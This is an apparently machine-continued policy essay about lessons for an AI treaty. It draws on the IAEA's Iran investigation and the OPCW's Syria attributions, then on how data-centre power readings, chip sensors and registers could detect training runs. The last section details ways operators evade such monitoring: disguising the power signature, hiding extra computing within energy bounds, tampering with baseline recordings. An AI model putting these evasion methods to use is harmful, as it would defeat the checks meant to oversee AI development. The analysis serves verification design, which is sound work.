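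In 2005 a member state told the IAEA about a collection of documents that staff came to call the "alleged studies". The agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) describes more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, presentation slides, videos and engineering drawings. They covered three Iranian projects: making "green salt", a uranium compound produced on the way to enrichment; testing high explosives and fast detonators; and redesigning the nose of the Shahab-3 missile to carry a new payload.

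Each project alone could have had an innocent purpose, so it mattered a great deal whether they were connected. In May 2008 the agency could not demonstrate to Iran that the uranium project and the missile project were linked. It later saw documents that linked them.

The staff questioned the state that supplied the file about its forensic checks and sources. They also compared the names, dates and technical details with other evidence. More than ten other states sent material such as purchase records, travel details and financial records. Staff interviewed people who had taken part, including a member of the smuggling network that had helped Iran with its centrifuges.

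One state reported that in 2003 Iran had set off a hemispherical shell of explosive at many points at once, a technique that can squeeze the core of a bomb evenly. The size of the device fitted the payload dimensions in the missile documents. The agency independently confirmed that such a design existed and which country it came from. It also established that a foreign expert had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, using three separate routes that included the expert himself. His stated job was to help make tiny diamonds with explosives.

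The expert's stay in Iran is the strongest of these points because the agency did not have to rely on a government's claim. The matching dimensions are weaker evidence, since anyone forging both sets of documents would have made them agree. The agency called its sources independent, but intelligence services share material with their allies, and an outsider can't tell how many of the ten states were repeating one another.

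### Iran asks for copies

Between February and May 2008 the agency showed Iran some of the material. Iran answered with a 117-page assessment. It accepted that some of the names of people, places and organisations were correct, but called the documents forged and focused on faults in their form and format. It also objected that it had seen only electronic versions and could not prove a forgery without copies, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008).

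The agency said it could not release the documents without permission from the states that had supplied them. ElBaradei (2008), in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei*, told the board in June that the agency had received much of the file only electronically and was "not authorized to provide copies to Iran". He added that releasing the parts that would not help anyone build a bomb would clearly help the investigation. At a later board meeting he asked the supplying states to allow this, but they did not. According to a leaked American cable published by Scoop, a New Zealand news site, Cuba asked about the copies late that year and a senior agency official replied that nothing had changed. American diplomats complained in the cable that Cuba and Iran were trying to put the onus on the United States.

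The file included a May 2003 letter about Kimia Maadan, an Iranian company, with handwritten notes on it. In January 2008 Iran gave the agency the same letter without the notes, as Common Dreams (2008) reported. Critics took this as a sign of forgery, but somebody in Iran could have written on one copy and left another clean. The version in the file was electronic, so there was no ink or paper to test without the original. The agency also asked to see Iran's originals of the Kimia Maadan letters and contracts, so both sides were waiting for originals they did not have.

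Iran's complaint was fair about documents like this one, but it was a poor reason for refusing everything else. The agency had suggested several steps that did not depend on the originals. Iran could mark which passages were true and which were invented, let inspectors into three workshops named in the file, or send its engineers to discuss the missile studies. Iran replied that some of this would expose its conventional missile secrets, which is a reasonable worry, and the agency offered to work out ways to protect them. According to the agency, Iran did not engage substantively with the subject after August 2008.

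### The annex of November 2011

The secretariat also faced claims from the other side that it was withholding information about Iran. ElBaradei rejected them in September 2009, and the IAEA's *Recent Media Report on Iran* repeated that the agency had "no concrete proof" of a nuclear weapon programme, past or present. Under a new Director General, the agency set out its evidence in an annex to its November 2011 report and judged the information to be "overall, credible".

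The staff could have judged the same documents "credible" without considering them "concrete proof", which is a different standard. The evidence had also grown in the meantime. But the annex summarised the documents without reproducing them, so readers could not tell how much of the change in assessment came from new evidence and how much from a new standard.

The annex concluded that Iran had carried out work relevant to a nuclear explosive under a structured programme until the end of 2003, when, according to member states, senior officials abruptly halted it. It added that some activities might still be going on, though the agency had much less information about the later years. Ten days after the report, the board passed a resolution expressing deep concern, as Hobbs describes. The board did not use this evidence to find Iran in non-compliance.

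### Uranium that the inspectors found

According to *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025), the agency paused its investigation from 2015 to 2018, while an international deal limited Iran's nuclear programme. In 2019 it began asking about places Iran had never declared, and this time it gave Iran detailed information about the basis for its questions.

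Inspectors then sampled three of four suspected locations: Turquzabad in 2019, and Varamin and a site called Marivan in 2020. They found particles of man-made uranium at all three, according to the IAEA (2025). Iran had cleared the fourth, Lavisan-Shian in Tehran, in 2003 and 2004.

The uranium particles found at Marivan partly vindicate the earlier intelligence. The 2011 annex had cited a member state's claim that Iran carried out large explosive experiments in the Marivan region. Iran could dismiss that claim as an invention, but not uranium that inspectors had collected themselves. Iran needed to explain the particles, though they don't prove that the experiments took place.

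Iran's explanations did not satisfy the agency. The board passed five resolutions between June 2020 and November 2024 calling on Iran to cooperate. In the last one, quoted in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the board told the Director General to produce a "comprehensive and updated assessment" by spring 2025. Governments therefore chose the subject and deadline of the report they would later vote on.

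### The report of 31 May 2025

The agency sent its report to member states on 31 May 2025. It concluded that three of the sites were part of "an undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work used undeclared nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material*, 2025).

It also found "no credible indications" of a continuing programme of that kind, a point that the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* calls critical. On this point, the 2025 report was therefore milder than the 2011 report.

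| | November 2011 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Organised work in the past | A structured programme until the end of 2003 | An undeclared structured programme until the early 2000s |
| Work since then | Some activities "may still be ongoing" | No credible indications of a continuing undeclared structured programme |
| Uranium in the weapons-related work | Available as metal but not used, according to member states | Some activities used undeclared nuclear material |
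| New physical evidence | Little | Particles from three undeclared sites |

Most of what was new concerned the uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025), an American group that has long been critical of Iran's programme, noted that the agency had for the first time directly connected the four sites with nuclear material missing in Iran. The agency could not say whether that material had been used up, had been mixed with declared stocks or was still hidden.

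The report raised a separate worry about Iran's activities at the time, because the country was the only state without nuclear weapons producing uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent that weapons designers want. Iran had declared this uranium, however, and the agency was measuring it.

Each side found passages in the report that supported its position. Iran's reply of 3 June, circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), cited the absence of credible indications as evidence that its programme was peaceful. At the same time, its foreign ministry called the report politically motivated and accused Israel of giving the agency false information, according to VOV World, a Vietnamese broadcaster.

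### The vote and the attack

On 12 June 2025 the board adopted a resolution drafted by the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Nineteen members voted for it, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and 11 abstained (Al-Monitor, 2025). The resolution found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement.

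The board had found that Iran failed to account for old nuclear material, but not that it was building a bomb. The majority was also so narrow that the resolution, like the one on Syria, would have failed under the test ban's voting rule for inspections.

Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined in. The vote is unlikely to have caused the attack, because such a campaign takes more than a day to plan, and UN Geneva (2025) was already reporting rumours of an Israeli strike on the day of the vote. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman that Saturday. Still, the finding made it easier to defend the attack by saying that an international body had just condemned Iran.

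The Director General, Rafael Grossi, was more careful about the evidence. In a 2025 interview with the Associated Press, he warned that Iran's stock of 60 per cent uranium could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to make them, but added that this did not mean Iran had a bomb. His warning concerned declared uranium and a decision that Iran had not been shown to have taken, neither of which was the subject of the board's finding.

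### What the agency can still verify

The agency lost most of its access to Iran. In late June 2025 Iran suspended cooperation under a new law, citing safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). In August the agency gave notice of inspections at three facilities that had not been bombed. By late 2025, its monthly check on the highly enriched uranium was overdue (IAEA, 2025).

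The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that nuclear facilities were hit in this war too. In June the agency told Iran it could not suspend its safeguards agreement "under any circumstances", according to Dawn's *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026).

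On 9 September 2026 the board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) attributes the referral to Iran's failure to cooperate over the old uranium traces. Iran's foreign ministry replied that any "non-compliance" stemmed from the attacks on its facilities. That is a plausible defence for keeping inspectors out since June 2025, but it can't explain the years of unanswered questions before then.

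Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that by mid-November the agency's inspectors had visited only one facility since June 2025, the Bushehr power station, most recently in September. They had not been able to verify the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The agency also did not know the exact location of Iran's newest enrichment plant, at Isfahan, or whether it held any nuclear material. Iran had declared the plant in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began.

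Iran says talks about inspections can't go ahead while the American president is threatening further attacks. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the four Western sponsors accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November. Iran's ambassador replied that this blamed the victim instead of the aggressor, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

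The test ban's seismic network would have kept recording through a war like this one, because most of its stations are in other countries. But safeguards inspectors need the consent of the state they are inspecting. Power meters inside a data centre would also need that consent, and a government that felt threatened could switch them off.

### What the accused should be allowed to see

A secretariat that refused all secret intelligence would probably have missed a good deal in Iran. According to the 2011 report, Iran declared three enrichment plants only after the agency had learned of them from other sources. But a secretariat that uses intelligence it can't show to the accused has to ask everyone else to trust its judgement, including people who remember the forged documents about Iraq, which the agency exposed as forgeries.

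The Iranian investigation suggests a workable compromise in which inspectors use intelligence to decide where to look but base formal findings on what they collect. That is roughly how the agency moved from the file of 2005 to the samples of 2019 and 2020. A government that supplies documents could also agree in advance which pages the accused may have, since ElBaradei thought many were harmless. Some governments would then supply less, and the secretariat would have to decide whether a tip it can never share is worth having.

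An AI treaty could more easily copy the use of shared intelligence to find a site than the use of physical traces to establish what happened there. A rival state might well be the first to spot an undeclared data centre by satellite, and inspectors could then visit it. Uranium particles survived at Varamin for well over a decade after the work there ended, but a finished training run may leave behind only the operator's own logs, which the operator can delete.

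### Who controls the agency's words

The secretariat worded the May report with some care, and governments then quoted whichever sentence helped them. They had done the same with its earlier reports. Six old UN sanctions resolutions on Iran began to apply again on 27 September 2025. Britain later defended their return, telling the Security Council that more than 60 IAEA reports had detailed Iran's nuclear escalation, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*. China accused the countries concerned of political manipulation.

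No drafting rule can stop selective quotation, but the agency could make it harder, for instance by stating in the same sentence what it had concluded about the past and what it had not found in the present. A short public summary would also help, since the May report was confidential and most people learned of it from journalists who had seen a copy. The harder problem is that the board orders reports on the subjects it chooses, and the staff can't decline a question just because the answer might arrive at a dangerous moment.

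Inspection data can do more damage than a quotation. In December 2025 Iran Daily, a government newspaper, published the argument that anything inspectors learned at the bombed sites would go to the board, then to governments, and then to the enemy, who could use it to plan the next attack. The United States, a board member that votes on Iran's file, had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The agency's confidentiality rules are meant to prevent such leaks. There is no public proof that they failed here, but a government that expects another strike won't wait for proof. Iran also complained in November 2026 about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. A member state could one day pass some of that information to the agency.

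### Whether one report should decide so much

Formally, consequences did not depend on the May report alone. Five resolutions had come before it, and after a finding of non-compliance the board must vote again to send a case to the Security Council. Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution* notes that the board also took two steps the first time, finding non-compliance in 2005 and referring the case in February 2006. The steps were a little over four months apart that time and almost fifteen months apart the second time.

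The gap between the two votes gives an accused state time to answer and diplomats time to bargain. Iran did little to explain the uranium in the six years before the finding, so it is hard to argue that the process was too quick. But a slow process also gives a state with something to hide time to clear sites, as Iran did at Lavisan-Shian.

But none of these steps bound Israel, which is not a party to the NPT, or prevented the United States from joining the attack. The attack also left the agency knowing much less. Until June 2025 inspectors could measure Iran's most dangerous uranium, but seventeen months later nobody outside Iran could show where all of it was. An AI treaty could space out its votes and sanctions in the same way, but it would still need its most powerful members to promise not to act alone on a finding.

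## Chemical weapons in Syria: giving a secretariat the power to name the attacker

Iran clearly had to answer for the uranium particles found there, because a state with a safeguards agreement is responsible for the nuclear material on its territory. It is harder to establish who is responsible for a gas attack in a civil war, because several forces may be fighting over the same town and each can blame another. Investigators can therefore prove that someone released chlorine without knowing who did it.

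The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the convention that has banned chemical weapons since 1997. Its 193 member states meet in a Conference, and 41 of them sit on its Executive Council. Syria joined in 2013 under international pressure, after a nerve agent attack killed hundreds of people in rebel-held Ghouta. It gave up the chemicals it declared, but chemical attacks there continued.

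### From "whether" to "who"

In 2014 the OPCW created a fact-finding mission that could say whether chemical weapons had been used in Syria but not who had used them. The test ban's staff are allowed to say even less about an explosion.

The UN Security Council went further in 2015 and set up the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the OPCW and the UN ran together, to identify the attackers. It blamed Syria's armed forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, Syria for the use of sarin, a nerve agent, at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and Islamic State for two attacks. Russia, Syria's chief ally, vetoed the renewal of its mandate in late 2017, within weeks of the Khan Shaykhun report. Russia also vetoed several later attempts to restart investigations, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*. The fact-finding mission kept confirming attacks, but no one was responsible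 for identifying the attackers, which the OPCW's Director-General called a "major gap".

Eleven governments, most of them Western, then asked for a special session of the Conference, where no state has a veto. On 27 June 2018 the Conference adopted a British proposal by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions, according to McLeish's *Chemical weapons*. The 82 were a large majority of the votes cast for or against, but only 42 per cent of the membership. Opposition went well beyond Syria's allies, with India, South Africa and the Philippines voting against alongside Russia, China, Iran and Syria.

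The OPCW decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) required the secretariat to "identify the perpetrators" of chemical attacks in Syria, whether or not Syria agreed. Elsewhere, the Director-General may help identify attackers only if a state investigating an attack on its own territory asks for help.

Opponents then tried to block funding for the new work. In October the council voted 27 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a budget that included it, one vote short of the required two-thirds of all council members. The Conference, which does not count abstentions, passed the budget in November by 99 to 27.

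### Whether the convention allows it

Russia argued that only the Security Council may coerce states, and that attribution is one of the most important parts of that power. Iran said the convention gives the secretariat no right to assign responsibility. On this view, the members would have had to amend the convention before giving the secretariat that right.

The majority replied that attribution was already within the convention's scope, and the decision cites articles in support. Under these, the Conference may decide any matter within that scope and must review compliance. The secretariat carries out verification and must tell the council about any doubts over compliance that it has been unable to resolve with the state concerned.

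Russia's point about coercion is weak. Identifying whose helicopter dropped a cylinder doesn't force anyone to do anything, and the Security Council had itself given investigators this task until Russia stopped them. Russia's argument about amendment is better. A duty to report unresolved doubts is narrower than a power to name an air force unit, and a state that joined in 1997 could fairly say it had never agreed to that power. The drafters of an AI treaty could avoid this dispute by explicitly granting or excluding the power in the original text.

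The majority still left findings of non-compliance to governments, acting through the council and the Conference. The secretariat's investigators establish facts but may not make such findings.

### How the team gets to a name

The Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. It investigates only attacks that the fact-finding mission has confirmed or judged likely and that the joint mechanism did not report on. It can't compel anyone to hand over evidence, so it relies on witnesses, governments, satellite images, authenticated videos and outside experts.

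Its fifth report, OPCW (2026), covers a chlorine cylinder that hit a valley at Kafr Zeita, a town north of Hama, on 1 October 2016. The investigators began with four possible explanations. An aircraft might have dropped the cylinder, or someone might have launched or released the chemical in another way. Opponents of the government might also have staged the scene, either by releasing real gas beside an old cylinder or by filming actors.

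The OPCW's chain of custody for this cylinder, the record of who held it and when, starts on 12 April 2017, more than six months after the attack. The team used chemical evidence to fill much of that gap. Chlorine gas strips the zinc from brass and leaves red-brown copper, which corrosion soon covers. Photographs taken about 15 hours after the attack showed a red-brown valve, so the cylinder had been exposed to chlorine very recently and was not left over from an earlier strike. A forensic institute and two OPCW-approved laboratories also found markers of chlorine gas in all 12 samples they analysed from the cylinder.

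The damage showed that the cylinder had been dropped from an aircraft. A ballistics expert calculated that it hit the ground at about 120 metres a second. The valley is at most 30 metres deep, and a fall from that height would reach only about 24 metres a second. Another expert ran more than 40,000 simulated drops, which narrowed the source to a helicopter at more than 550 metres or a plane no higher than 150. Twenty witnesses had seen or heard a helicopter. Thirteen airbases were within range, but rebels without aircraft held six of them and another was too close to the front. Four of the remaining six housed the right type of helicopter, and pilots, military experts and witnesses pointed the team to Hama.

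The team concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinder. This standard, which international fact-finding bodies commonly use, requires a sufficient and reliable body of information but less certainty than a criminal conviction. The team applied the standard seriously, since it declined to say who had given the order. Abdulghany (2026), in *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use*, argues that Syrian prosecutors should charge a detainee only if they can identify a specific incident and evidence.

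The report cites earlier attacks with similar cylinders as a pattern that fits its conclusion, but the team itself had attributed three of them, so a mistake in one would make the evidence for the next look stronger than it was. The team also never reached Kafr Zeita, although Syria's new government gave it access to the country and some documents.

### Five reports and what states did with them

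| Report | Attack | Chemical | Whom the team named |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin and chlorine | Syrian air force |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Mustard agent | Islamic State |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |

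The team published no report in 2025, but its members worked inside Syria for the first time that year, after the fall of President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

Governments acted on the first two reports. Western states pressed the council to condemn Syria, according to AFP's *Western powers seek condemnation of Syria over sarin attacks* (2020), and in July 2020 it adopted a decision on Syria's possession and use of chemical weapons. In April 2021, nine days after the Saraqib report, the Conference suspended Syria's voting rights. By the third report, there were few rights left to suspend. Director-General Fernando Arias said that it was "up to the international community to take action", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*.

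Syria rejected every accusation while Assad was in power. On 9 July 2026 the council restored its rights by consensus (Eyon, 2026, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*). Six weeks earlier, inspectors had reported finding dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets from the Assad years (Associated Press, 2026). The find confirms that Syria had hidden part of its arsenal, but it can't show who carried out a particular attack.

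### Douma

The attack on Douma, a city outside Damascus, came during the Syrian army's offensive to retake it. The United States, Britain and France fired missiles at Syria a week later, before inspectors had reached the site. Three powerful members of the OPCW therefore had a stake in inspectors finding that a chemical attack had taken place, while Syria and Russia had a stake in them finding that it had not.

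In March 2019 the fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical had been used as a weapon. It thought the chemical was "likely" to be chlorine gas and called it "possible" that the gas came from two yellow cylinders at the scene, as al-bab (2019) summarises. Two months later a website published an assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. He thought the cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from the air, which would suggest that rebels had staged the attack.

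Brendan Whelan, the main author of the mission's first draft, had a different complaint. According to Whelan (2026), the team consulted German toxicologists in June 2018, they ruled out chlorine as the cause of more than 40 deaths, and the final report left their opinion out. He wrote to Arias in March 2019 and received a reply that June reminding him of his secrecy agreement. Two of his former colleagues received an email, which the OPCW later submitted to a tribunal, saying that the Director-General's instructions were "to not engage with this person".

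The organisation's inquiry, OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), gave a different account. Henderson was not a member of the mission and had not seen its witness interviews, laboratory results or outside engineering studies. He had also given secret files to university professors after his team leader told him not to contact outsiders. Whelan had agreed in writing to the interim report of July 2018 and left that August, before the mission did most of its analysis. The inquiry found that both had broken confidentiality rules, but it did not have the evidence to say that either had leaked the assessment to the website.

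The inquiry did not examine whether the two men were right. When Syria raised this, the OPCW answered that assessing the content was outside the inquiry's scope, according to the reply attached to the *Note Verbal* (2020) from Syria's Permanent Mission to the OPCW.

In January 2023, the investigation team concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped both cylinders and that one had released chlorine so fast, and in such high concentrations, that it killed 43 people inside the building (OPCW (2023)). The team had considered 70 samples and 66 witness statements, run trial drops of cylinders and tested theories that the attack had been staged, though Syria kept it away from the site. Syria called the team's account fabricated.

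Whelan won his case against the OPCW at the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which awarded him 20,000 euros. The judges ruled on due process, not on what happened in Douma, according to al-bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria* (2026), whose author has written a book disputing the claims of fakery. ScheerPost (2026), which takes Whelan's side, reports that the OPCW admitted during the case that it had concealed the toxicologists' input.

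On this evidence the two inspectors were probably wrong about the attack, since the 2023 investigation was much larger than anything either had seen. But they had reason to complain about how the organisation treated their objections. The OPCW said that Henderson's assessment touched on responsibility, which the fact-finding mission could not consider, and told him to pass it to the new investigation team. Yet the mission had hired three engineering experts of its own to study the same cylinders. Whether the cylinders fell from the sky helps to show both whether there was an attack and who carried it out, so the same evidence was relevant to both mandates. An AI secretariat that was allowed to identify a forbidden training run but not to say who was responsible would have a similar problem with an operator's logs, which may show both the workload and the customer.

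### A rule for recording dissent

The OPCW responded to the leaks with more confidentiality training, yearly declarations by staff and a review of its secrecy rules. None of these gave inspectors a way to record their disagreement with a report.

A better rule would require every report to list the expert opinions investigators requested, including those they rejected, and explain each rejection. In the Douma report, this might have taken one paragraph saying that some toxicologists doubted chlorine had caused the deaths and why the mission disagreed. The experts could have stayed anonymous. Readers would have learned of the doubt from the OPCW itself in March 2019.

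Staff should also be able to file a short technical objection before publication, and the team leader should have to answer it in an annex. The right would have to depend on having worked with the evidence, because Henderson was not on the mission's official list but had helped to measure the scene at one of the two locations and to process the cylinders. Whelan had left six months before the final report, so the rule would also need to cover former staff, at least for evidence they had handled. Somebody outside the investigating team should check that the annex is complete, because the people who wrote the report have a reason to trim it.

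The rule has costs. Syria and Russia would have quoted a published objection at every meeting, but they did that with the leaked one anyway, and could also say that the secretariat had hidden it. A government might also press one of its nationals on the staff to dissent. The risk of interference is real, since Dutch intelligence caught Russian officers in The Hague preparing to hack the OPCW's network in April 2018. But a planted objection would have to contain a technical argument, which other specialists could examine.

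## What signals from AI data centres can show

When a training run ends, the chips go on to the next job, and outsiders have only the measurements and records made at the time and the memories of the people who worked on it. The run leaves no object like the Kafr Zeita cylinder, on which laboratories could still find chemical marks from chlorine months after the attack.

An AI treaty body would therefore have to collect most of its evidence while the chips are running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways an operator could break the rules. It could lie about a declared job, openly declare a forbidden job and hope nobody notices, run an undeclared job on chips the body knows about, or keep chips the body doesn't know about. Most signals help with only one or two of these. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates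 20 mechanisms for readiness and finds that the ones a treaty would need most, such as meters built into the chips, are the least mature.

| Signal | What it reveals | Readiness | Secrets in the raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns the chips and where they are | Could start soon | Location and size of sites |
| Satellite images | That a large site exists | In use | Few |
| Power meter for a whole site | The rhythm of the computing | Meters exist; spotting training has worked in simulation | When a company trains, and roughly at what scale |
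| Power sensor on one chip | The kind of workload | Laboratory tests | Possibly the model's design |
| Taps on the network between chips | The data the chips exchange | Needs development | Code and parts of the model |
| Declared workloads, partly re-run | Whether the declared job took place | Needs a computer both sides trust | Model, code and training data |
| Inspections | Number of chips, signs of tampering | Could start soon | Whatever the inspectors see |
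| Whistleblowers and interviews | Purpose, orders, hidden sites | Could start soon | Whatever the person knows |
| States' intelligence | Potentially any of these | In use | The state's own sources |

### Finding the chips

A register of AI chips, kept like the IAEA's plutonium accounts, is feasible because so few companies make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes 1.1 million of the rest to China, and the others belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough to fill a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each.

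Satellites can find large data centres. Ten thousand H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. One program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. Smaller sites are easier to hide, since a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the computing needed for a dangerous model falls, the search for hidden sites will fail before the other parts of a treaty do. Even now, they say, nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

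Satellite images are the closest thing an AI treaty has to the open seismic record. Epoch AI used them, with building permits and company documents, to find sites that hold about 15 per cent of AI chips, and it didn't need anyone's permission. Seismic waves from an explosion travel through other countries, where anyone may record them and study the source. Satellite images show a data centre's roof and cooling towers, but the signals that reveal what its chips are computing mostly stay within the site, so an outsider can measure them only if the operator or its government allows an instrument inside.

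### What power readings reveal

When thousands of chips train a model together, they compute and exchange results in step, about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls with each cycle. Chips that answer users' questions don't produce this regular pattern, because requests start and finish at different times.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that follows the beat of AI training in a data centre's power use, even when it speeds up or slows down. Two meter readings a second are enough. In five-minute recordings, the program caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of lawful recordings. Over the 288 five-minute periods in a day, that error rate would give each lawful site about three false alarms, so the researchers added up the evidence over a whole day, which cut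 false alarms to roughly one site in a thousand. They also tried eight ways of disguising the beat. Only one worked well, and its strongest form hid 13 per cent of runs for a day but required 93 per cent more computing.

All of this was simulated, because companies keep facility-scale power measurements private. The researchers built their own model of lawful computing and haven't compared it with recordings from a real site. They also warn that some lawful work has a similar beat, such as a large batch of stored questions that the chips answer together. If the treaty allows small training runs, the beat won't show whether a run is small enough.

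Sensors on single chips give more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current flowing into one Nvidia chip in 930 five-second recordings. Their program distinguished training from answering questions and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on previously unseen AI models. As recently as April, Ansari wrote that nobody had published false alarm rates for this kind of detection, so the field has moved quickly.

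These programs learn what training looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried the reverse, recording only the work that the operator had declared and raising an alarm at anything else. On one chip, the method caught all 188 bursts of training that he had mixed into declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One false alarm is far too little data to establish a rate, but if that rate held across 10,000 chips, each with its own monitor, a site would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. A treaty body would have to combine the readings somehow before a person looked at them.

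An alarm of this kind means only that the chip's activity didn't match the declared work. Ordinary scientific computing set it off almost all the time, as did a training run that discarded its results. Kimpson compares the alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which requires inspectors to ask questions but doesn't establish a violation. The method also needs a good recording of the declared work. When the recording covered a single day, the method flagged 29 per cent of the same work on other days, and an operator who tampered with the recording could prevent an alarm during a forbidden run. Inspectors should therefore watch the recording being made, and later run a known training job to check that it sets off the alarm.

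Recognising training is easier than measuring how much computing took place, which is what a cap on training would need. The power bill doesn't settle it:

energy used = number of operations × energy per operation + overhead

An electricity meter records only total energy use. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the energy per operation on one type of chip at 1.10 to 2.19 trillionths of a joule, depending partly on the numbers the chip was multiplying. The same energy could therefore support a certain amount of computing or nearly twice as much. In a real test, they hid extra computing equal to 41 per cent of the chip's declared capacity without raising total energy use above what honest work could have used. Their theoretical worst case is 116 per cent, because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work.

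If the verifier re-runs the declared job on its own chips to learn how much energy it should use, the worst case falls to about 34 per cent. This requires knowing how fast the operator's chips were running, and no method for checking that is ready. If every assumption is favourable, the figure drops to 6 per cent. Power readings are therefore much more useful as a reason to question a site than as proof that someone exceeded a cap.

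The most informative readings are also the most dangerous to share. Kimpson and colleagues cite earlier work in which outsiders reconstructed an AI model's design from the magnetic field around a chip. A meter that takes infrequent readings on the main cable reveals much less.

### Checking what the operator declares

An operator that declares its computing jobs can also let a verifier check them. In partial re-running, the verifier picks a few random stretches of a declared training run, repeats them from the saved model and compares the results with the operator's. Baker and colleagues note that an operator might be able to fake results it never computed, so the verifier needs further tests. Re-running also requires access to the model, code and data, which companies guard closely.

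Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors can count chips and install cameras to check that none leave the building. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips, so that each group can still run trained models but can't efficiently join a large training run. Because this doesn't require access to the company's code, it is one of the more promising ideas for a treaty between rivals.

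Employees know things that no instrument records, such as what a run was for and who ordered it. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes among the methods closest to ready, but their value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A large training project probably involves too many people for a government to be sure of everyone's loyalty. But in a country that jails leakers, reporting would take great courage, and an accused government could call any informant a foreign agent. Intelligence services can work without the suspected state's consent, but other member states have trouble checking their reports, as the IAEA found in Iran.

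### Why an alert cannot be an accusation

Suppose a treaty body screens each of 2,000 clusters (groups of chips that work together) once a day. The screening wrongly flags a lawful cluster one time in a thousand. Two violations happen each year, and each has a 90 per cent chance of setting off an alert. These numbers are invented.

The body makes 730,000 checks a year. These produce about 730 false alarms and, on average, 1.8 real alerts, so about one alert in 400 is real. If analysts looked at every alert, cleared 95 per cent of the false alarms and never dismissed a real one, about one in 21 of the remaining alerts would be real.

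| | False alarms a year | Real alerts a year | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening alone | 730 | 1.8 | 0.25% |
| After analysts clear 95% of false alarms | 36.5 | 1.8 | 4.7% |
| After a further, independent test | 0.4 | 1.6 | about 82% |

For the last row, the further test wrongly confirms one false alarm in a hundred and misses one real violation in ten.

The screening is 99.9 per cent accurate on lawful clusters, so any one operator would face a false alarm only about once in three years, but a country that hosts 500 of the clusters would get one every other day. Even if violations were a hundred times as common, only about one in five of the screening's alerts would be correct. At two violations a year, even the alerts that survive the analysts' review would be wrong about 19 times in 20. A secretariat that published them as accusations would soon lose its members' trust.

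The invented figures are not unusually pessimistic. The simulated power test had about the same false alarm rate as they do after a day of accumulating evidence, and it caught 87 per cent of the best-disguised runs.

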